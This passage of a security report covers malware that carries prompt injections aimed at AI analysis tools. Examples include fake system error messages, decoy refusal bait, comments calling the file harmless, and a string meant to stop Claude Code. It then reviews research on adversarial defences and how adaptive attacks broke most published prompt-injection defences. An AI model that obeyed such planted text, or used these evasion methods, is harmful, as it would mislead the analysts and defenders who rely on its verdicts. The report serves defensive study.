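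Gaslight, which SentinelLABS analysed a year later, was much more serious. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that gives an attacker remote control and can steal browser data and the file where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS links it to North Korea with high confidence because Apple's malware scanner identifies it with one of a group of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean attackers.

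Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text, formatted to resemble those that an analysis tool sends to its own model. They report that the session has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, and that operations keep failing. A model that treated them as real might stop the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. The messages do not ask the model to call the file harmless, but the attacker would still benefit if the analysis was never completed.

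SentinelLABS does not report any victims or any test of whether the fake messages work. The sample had been on VirusTotal since 22 May 2026, and a month later none of the site's scanners that examine files without running them had flagged it. This evasion should not be credited to the fake messages, because they were written for a language model and a conventional scanner would not process them as instructions. SentinelLABS also had only the file, without the settings an operator supplies when the malware starts, so it couldn't observe a complete attack.

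### Later cases

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script installed a program that brings in further malware. The attackers had put a decoy request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. Language models are trained to refuse such requests, and the attackers seem to have hoped that an AI scanner would stop reading before it reached the malicious part.

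ESET calls this an attempt, and takes the comment as a sign that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. That is a reasonable guess, but adding a comment takes little effort, so the group may have included it without knowing anything about the target's scanner.

ESET and SentinelLABS also list cases from software supply-chain attacks, in which criminals plant malware in packages that other programmers download. In one campaign, Python packages opened with invented system instructions and material meant to make a language model refuse, and one prompt told the model to report the package as clean. Another package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its text limit before it got to the malicious script. Leaked code from a third attack contained a string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

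The broadest count comes from Talos. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) covers 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, from four malware families that contain text written for AI analysis tools. The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, predates Skynet by several months. It is a short, publicly available script that gives an attacker control of a computer, and a comment at the top describes the file to AI tools as a harmless program that only calculates prime numbers. In November 2025, Google listed it as malware seen in real operations.

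Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts, which Talos traced to at least four separate attackers. This is the clearest sign that the technique spread. It also suggests that some attackers put in little effort, since those who copied the comment unchanged probably didn't test it.

Talos tested the techniques, and the best of them swung the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is a good success rate for a line or two of text, and considerably better than Skynet's. It is a serious weakness if the model alone decides whether to let a file through, but if a company uses the model to help an analyst who has other evidence, misleading it may just waste some of the analyst's time.

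The text can also expose the attack, because harmless programs have little reason to tell an AI that they are harmless. Talos searches for such text. Fetterman argues that it will always be detectable because the model has to be able to read it, but this may be too confident, since a defender who can read the text still has to recognise it as an attack. Gaslight's fake error messages, for example, are harder to pick out than FRUITSHELL's comment.

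All these attacks are simple (C2 in Schröer and colleagues' scheme), which supports the claim that attackers prefer simple methods. They also show that attackers have started to treat the defender's AI as a target.

### Testing malware against security products

A case that became public in June 2026 is closer to the automated evasion in the laboratory studies. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to build a system for testing malware against endpoint detection and response products, the type that Prinos and Brush studied. Such a system lets an attacker change a file, see whether the product reacts and keep the versions it misses. Sophos connected the activity to ransomware and data theft.

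It is still unclear whether this testing counts as adversarial machine learning, because endpoint products combine learned models with signatures and hand-written rules, and an attacker who sees only that an alert has stopped doesn't know which part failed. Using AI to build the test system is also different from using AI to choose the changes. Sophos began its investigation after files from the test directory set off alerts on a customer's machine, so the attacker did not evade detection entirely.

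HONESTCUE's developer may have used a simpler version of the same practice. A single account uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, and Google thought the developer might be checking them against antivirus products.

Attackers have also tried to copy models. In February 2026 Google reported frequent attempts to clone Gemini from its answers, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Model stealing is a form of adversarial machine learning, but these attempts came from companies and researchers who apparently wanted a cheaper model of their own, and copying Gemini's reasoning does not help anyone get malware past a scanner. Google had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by the state-backed groups it tracks.

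### What the record misses

Each of these cases was discovered because a sample reached VirusTotal, a product raised an alert, or an AI company read the prompts. Successful evasions often raise no alarm, so the public record overrepresents failed and clumsy attempts by an unknown amount.

Prompt injections are probably over-represented for another reason. They are written in plain language, so an analyst who finds one can see at once what its author wanted, and researchers can search millions of files for similar wording. A few thousand extra bytes at the end of a program are harder to interpret, because they might be an attempt to fool a learned detector or padding left by an ordinary packing tool. If criminals were using the methods that McFadden and colleagues tested, the altered files could be in malware collections, labelled as ordinary obfuscation. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore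 only weak evidence that attackers seldom use these methods.

AI companies also see only what people ask their own models, so an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no record with any provider. In its May 2026 report, Google described services that sell anonymous access to leading models and automatically replace accounts as companies close them, which makes the prompts harder to trace to a known group.

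Tests of what AI models can do have had a similar gap. In its 2025 framework for evaluating AI's abilities in cyber attacks, Google DeepMind found that developers had tested whether a model could find a flaw or break into a system, but had paid less attention to whether it could do so without being caught. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a working detector.

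Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and frightening reports help to sell them. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the company's November 2026 findings to a general audience, also promotes Google's own AI defence product. Because Google owns Gemini, it also has an interest in showing that it catches people who misuse the model, and its reports regularly mention the accounts it has closed.

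The companies' findings are still worth taking seriously. The companies have the data, and Google's reports often separate what the analysts saw from what they believe. Findings that make the threat look smaller deserve extra trust, because they run against the company's commercial interest. For example, Check Point said that Skynet's trick had failed, Sophos discarded more than half of its AI cases, and Talos described the text tricks as inconsistent.

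General statements about the threat deserve less weight. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers have benefited from AI, though he presents this as an assumption. It is probably a safe one for AI in general, since translating a single email with a chatbot would count, but it does not mean that many attackers are trying to deceive the models that defenders use.

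## Whether defences hold against attackers who know them

Most tricks that attackers have tried on AI tools so far are fixed pieces of text, like FRUITSHELL's comment, and a defender who has seen one can search for it. An attacker who knows the defence will keep changing the trick until it works. Defences that stop nearly every known attack often fail against attackers who adapt. A few defences have a mathematical guarantee, but they cover a narrow range of changes or lose accuracy.

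### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds an attack into the training process. For each example x, the software searches a set of permitted changes, Δ(x), for the altered version x′ that the model handles worst, then adjusts the model to handle that version better. The aim is to choose θ, the model's adjustable numbers, so as to

minimise the average of max L(f_θ(x′), y), where x′ ranges over Δ(x)

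Here y is the correct label and L measures the model's error. The model learns to resist only the changes in Δ(x) that the search finds.

In Android tests by McFadden and colleagues, how well detectors held up depended on how the attack used in training searched for changes. The team trained one set of detectors against an older attack, which always picks the change that looks best at that moment and so reuses the same few. That attack still evaded these detectors 35.6% of the time, and the team's own agent evaded them 62.4% of the time. When the team trained detectors against the agent, which tries a wider variety of changes, both attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time.

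The hardened detectors were less accurate on unaltered apps. In the first month of testing, their average F1 score fell from 80.4% to 74.8%. One linear model's score fell from 78.7% to 60.8%, though an ordinary neural network's did not fall. When McFadden and colleagues retrained hardened detectors on new malware in the usual way, the detectors became more accurate again but easier to attack, so the team had to design a form of retraining that preserved both accuracy and resistance to attack.

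Nasr and colleagues point out in their work on Gmail's file-type model that an attacker can also apply the defender's adversarial training to substitute models and develop attacks against those.

### Detectors of altered inputs

A company may leave its model unchanged and add a second one that looks for signs of tampering. *MagNet* (2017) describes an influential design of this kind, tested on image classifiers. Its detector networks learn what normal inputs look like and reject anything too different. A "reformer" network then shifts the remaining inputs slightly towards normal ones, so that the classifier can recognise a slightly altered image. MagNet needs no examples of attacks, but its designers claimed success only against attackers who did not fully know the defence.

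MANDA applies a related idea to network traffic. *NetDiffuser* (2026) tests a new attack against MANDA and describes MANDA's two checks. The first compares the intrusion detector's classification of a flow with the flow's position among known kinds of traffic. A mismatch is suspicious, as when a flow lies among known attacks but is classified as harmless. The second checks whether the flow is very close to the boundary between two classes. Attacks that make the smallest change needed to evade the detector tend to end up there, but an attacker who knows about the check can make a slightly larger change.

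The main drawback of such detectors is false alarms. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) set their thresholds so that the added detector flagged 5% of ordinary test apps as suspicious. A company using the detector must then either hold these apps for further analysis or treat them as malicious.

### Groups of models

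Several models can vote on each input, so that an attacker has to fool most of them. This multiplies the computation required, because every model has to run. Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes, but the success of transfer attacks shows that they often make the same ones.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

A series of studies attacked published defences and showed researchers how weak their tests had been. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. It considered attackers who did not know the detector existed, those who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and those who knew both.

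Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their designers believed, even against attackers who were unaware of them. All ten failed against attackers with full knowledge of them. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on the simple digit images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time and had to make the changes to the image only about 10% larger.

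Later the same year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported a success rate above 99% for attackers who trained their own copy of MagNet, found images that fooled the copy and sent them to the original. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that attackers could bypass MagNet without knowing it was there, just by measuring the size of their changes differently from earlier attacks.

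*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) set out the rule that researchers now follow. The adaptive attack must come after the defence is complete, and any later change to the defence requires a new attack.

By 2020 nearly all new defences were published with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether better testing had produced better defences. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and circumvented all of them. Most gave no protection. The defences' designers all acknowledged that the attacks worked, except for one team that did not reply.

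The designers often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it to the new defence. Complicated defences, including one of the two ensemble defences, often depended on one or two parts, and attacking those parts was enough to break them. Many designers also claimed that their method strengthened adversarial training, but in many cases the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the model's mistakes.

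Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found the same pattern in malware detection. They used 23,196 Android apps, each described by 10,000 yes-or-no features, and gave the attacker full knowledge. Four defences that added a detector to an ordinary neural network failed more than 90% of the time when the attacker changed fewer than ten features, and every time when the attacker could change 20. Two adversarially trained models held up better against small changes, but an attack with no limit on changes beat them 99.45% and 96.62% of the time.

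The strongest defence, PAD-SMA, combines adversarial training with an added detector. In its designers' tests, none of 15 attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's new attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten feature changes and 94.56% with no limit. Both figures are worst cases because the researchers changed features without rebuilding the apps. PAD-SMA was only slightly more robust than the next best model, needed much more computing and misclassified harmless apps more often.

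### The Attacker Moves Second

The same weakness in testing reappeared when researchers began to protect language models. This weakness matters for security tools because malware like Gaslight now targets the models that analysts use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Previously reported attack success rates for most of them were close to zero. The table gives the highest success rate that automated adaptive attacks achieved.

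| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
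| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate models that screen the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate model that screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 95% |

For comparison, a fixed set of known attacks beat Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

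More than 500 people took part in an online contest and collectively succeeded at every task in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded at 69%. By 2025 the best way to test a language model's defences was still to have skilled people try to break them, although a simple program had long outperformed people at attacking image models.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a great deal of computing power and, in several tests, access to the screening model's score. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to beat. They still think screening models are worth having, because these models stop careless attackers.

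*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published defences against prompt injection, each more than half the time. It argues that defenders should combine several unrelated signals, since an attacker would have to evade them all. That is reasonable if the signals really are unrelated, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against a combination of several screening models. Those models had learned from similar examples, so the result does not show that a combination of more varied checks would fail.

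*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that learned from each failure, and ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups designed to keep secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one defence that held was an output filter, ordinary program code that checks each answer before the user sees it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

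The filter's task was easier than a malware scanner's, because a defender who knows the secrets can search a model's answer for them. If an injected instruction causes a model to call a malicious file harmless, the answer looks the same as a correct verdict on a harmless file. Such a filter could stop an analysis tool from sending out passwords, but it could not detect a wrong verdict.

### From a detector to a classifier

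So many detectors failed that researchers wondered whether detecting altered inputs was any easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any good detector can be turned into a good, though possibly very slow, classifier.

A detector here means a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust to changes of size e around an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Now suppose an attacker has moved x by at most e/2, producing x′. Tramèr's classifier works as follows:

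1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all the inputs within distance e/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use that input's label.

The search always finds something, because x itself lies within e/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Call the input it finds w. The distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to w:

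d(x, w) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

The detector correctly labels every input it accepts within distance e of x, so the label of w is correct. A detector robust to changes of size e therefore yields a classifier robust to changes of size e/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The search may take too long for anyone to use this classifier in practice, but the classifier is useful for checking claims about detectors. One detector of altered images reportedly had 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Researchers had tested most of them only against fixed attacks.

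The proof does not rule out those 12 claims. A detector might be that good, or unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts the second possibility because data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does.

### What the result means for malware

The e/2 result requires a distance in the mathematical sense, meaning that the distance from x to w equals the distance from w to x and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A useful distance of this kind is hard to find for malware, where the size of a change matters little if the program still works. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) adds that changes are easier in one direction. Ready-made tools can add a section to a program, but removing an imported function may require the source code.

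A researcher could count the changed features, as Jafari and Shameli-Sendi do, and the proof would hold for that count. But the count does not limit a real attacker. The proof requires a fixed e to halve, and there is no fixed e when an attacker can add 700 kilobytes to a file.

A simpler argument, which requires no measure of distance, does apply to malware. A malware scanner labels each file malicious or harmless, and an attacker evades it by getting a malicious file labelled harmless. Suppose a detector either recognised every altered version of every malicious file as malicious or rejected it. By treating each rejection as "malicious", which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call the conservative mode, the scanner would classify all the altered malware correctly, without a slow search. A claim to detect all altered malware is therefore as strong as a claim to classify it all correctly, and deserves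 the same doubt.

This doesn't make robust malware detection impossible. The attacker's limits are different from those in image recognition, and some designs take advantage of them.

### Guarantees by voting on noisy copies

A certified method proves that no change within a stated range can alter the model's answer. The most common one is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change by the attacker gets lost in the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with spread σ, and the winning answer has probability p above one half, the answer stays the same for every change up to size

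R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. It is 0 when p is one half and rises with p, so a narrow majority provides almost no guarantee.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with σ = 0.3 in which the model classifies 90 of 100 noisy copies of a file as malicious. Because 100 copies are only a sample, the paper uses a cautious estimate of about 0.78 for p, the probability that a noisy copy is classified as malicious. This gives a radius of about 0.23. In principle, no smaller change to the file's features could make the model classify it as harmless.

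Their own detector does not meet the formula's conditions. The formula assumes noise on every feature the attacker might change, but the detector blanks out some groups of features at random and adds noise to only some of the rest. The calculated radius is therefore not a valid guarantee for this design.

The test on real files was also too easy. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's code but not what it does. The unprotected model still caught 99.80% of it, and the smoothed model caught 99.86%. The models differed clearly only when they added random noise to the features, similar to the noise used to train the smoothed model. Other certified malware detectors they list cover specific changes, such as one continuous block of altered bytes or material added to the end of a file.

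*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied smoothing to language models that classify network flows. It added noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as port numbers and the sizes of the packets they send. The models also had to train on noisy examples. Without this training, most were no better than guessing once the noise was added.

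On two datasets, Li could guarantee a correct answer for 55% to 100% of flows when the attacker could shift each of these features by 5% of its range. On a third, Li could guarantee a correct answer for at most 24% of flows with the standard training, and training with more noisy copies raised this to 69% and 76% for the two models tested. Checking each flow took 220 runs of a language model.

The guarantee usually does not cover an attacker who switches even one of the features that are flags. A flag can only be 0 or 1, so switching it is a change of size 1, and the typical guaranteed radius was between 0.45 and 0.96. The guarantee also assumes that all the other features stay the same, although linked ones, such as the flow's rate, would change too.

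### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Gimenez and colleagues instead set no limit on how much the attacker can change a file. They use features that the attacker can raise but not lower, together with a monotonic model, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If the model calls a file malicious, it will still call it malicious whatever the attacker adds.

The four-word spam filter becomes monotonic if every negative weight is set to zero. The two ordinary words then no longer count as evidence that a message is legitimate, so the padded message scores 3.5 and goes to the spam folder. But a genuine message containing all four words, which used to score 2.0 and get through, now also scores 3.5 and goes to the spam folder. A spammer can still evade the filter by misspelling a suspicious word, because that removes a feature.

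Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections and of imported functions. They compared models that used these features with models that used the much larger EMBER set, and ran eight attacks on 200 pieces of malware. In the ranking column, 1 means the model scores every malicious file above every harmless one.

| Model | Features | Ranking | Malware that no attack hid |
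|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | EMBER | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Random forest | The chosen 40 | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | The chosen 40 | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | The chosen 40 | 0.762 | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | The chosen 40 | 0.690 | 100% |

The monotonic trees that gave this guarantee ranked files far worse than ordinary trees with the same features, and few companies would accept a scanner that weak. A monotonic model also gave no protection with EMBER's features, because an attacker can lower the values of many of them. For example, adding text to a file reduces the share of every byte value that the text doesn't contain.

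Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, using the 40 chosen features. It has no guarantee, but it lost little accuracy, and only three of the 200 files got past it. Each attack had only 60 seconds, so a patient attacker would probably do better. Adversarial training with the full EMBER set was another good compromise. About 95% of attacks failed, and the models ranked files as well as before.

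Even the guarantee depends on a correct list of what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the source code, which is often true of criminals who rent malware. Its writer can remove imported functions and recompile it. Packing, which hides part of a program until it runs, may also lower some of the counts. McFadden and colleagues' detectors failed similarly when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the training had left out.

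### Secrecy, limited queries and exposure

Defenders reply that these tests assume the attacker knows too much and risks too little. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept that an attacker might know everything about a classifier, but think the attacker is less likely to know everything about a separate detector as well. They also object that whoever moves second has the advantage, and that a defender who learned about the new attack could respond by changing the defence.

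Keeping a defence secret has had mixed results. It did little for MagNet, because an attacker could train a copy. Attacks on MELON, which relies on a hidden prompt, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the defence and 95% when they did, so secrecy helped only a little. The secret key in Gmail's file-type model worked better, because an attacker who knows the whole design still cannot reproduce the key.

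Limiting queries has clearer benefits for language models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several models against an automated attacker built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most robust defender, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 66% of attacks when the attacker could use the full number of queries and 87% when it was limited to 150. A service could impose such a limit without changing the model.

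The same measure would do much less for the Android detectors. McFadden and colleagues' agent needed an average of 7.4 queries per app. It still evaded detection within 20 queries 73.0% of the time when the detector it had practised on differed from the target in design, features and the age of its training data. A query limit low enough to stop it would also hinder ordinary users.

Hiding the verdict altogether helped more. Against the hardest target, the agent succeeded 41.1% of the time when it could see the verdicts, but files it had prepared in advance succeeded only 4.2% of the time. A mail service can partly hide its verdicts by delaying or varying its response, but an antivirus program can't because it has to alert its owner when it finds something.

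Researchers and defenders also disagree about what counts as success. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence offers no real computational barrier if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. For a company that faces mass attacks rather than targeted ones, forcing attackers to spend a day of computing on each file would be an excellent result.

Published success rates do not account for the risk of exposure. On a live service, unlike in the laboratory, a failed query may get the attacker's account closed or give the defender a sample of the new attack. An attacker with an offline copy of the product avoids that risk, so defences that only slow attackers down are most useful on services where the defender can observe every attempt.
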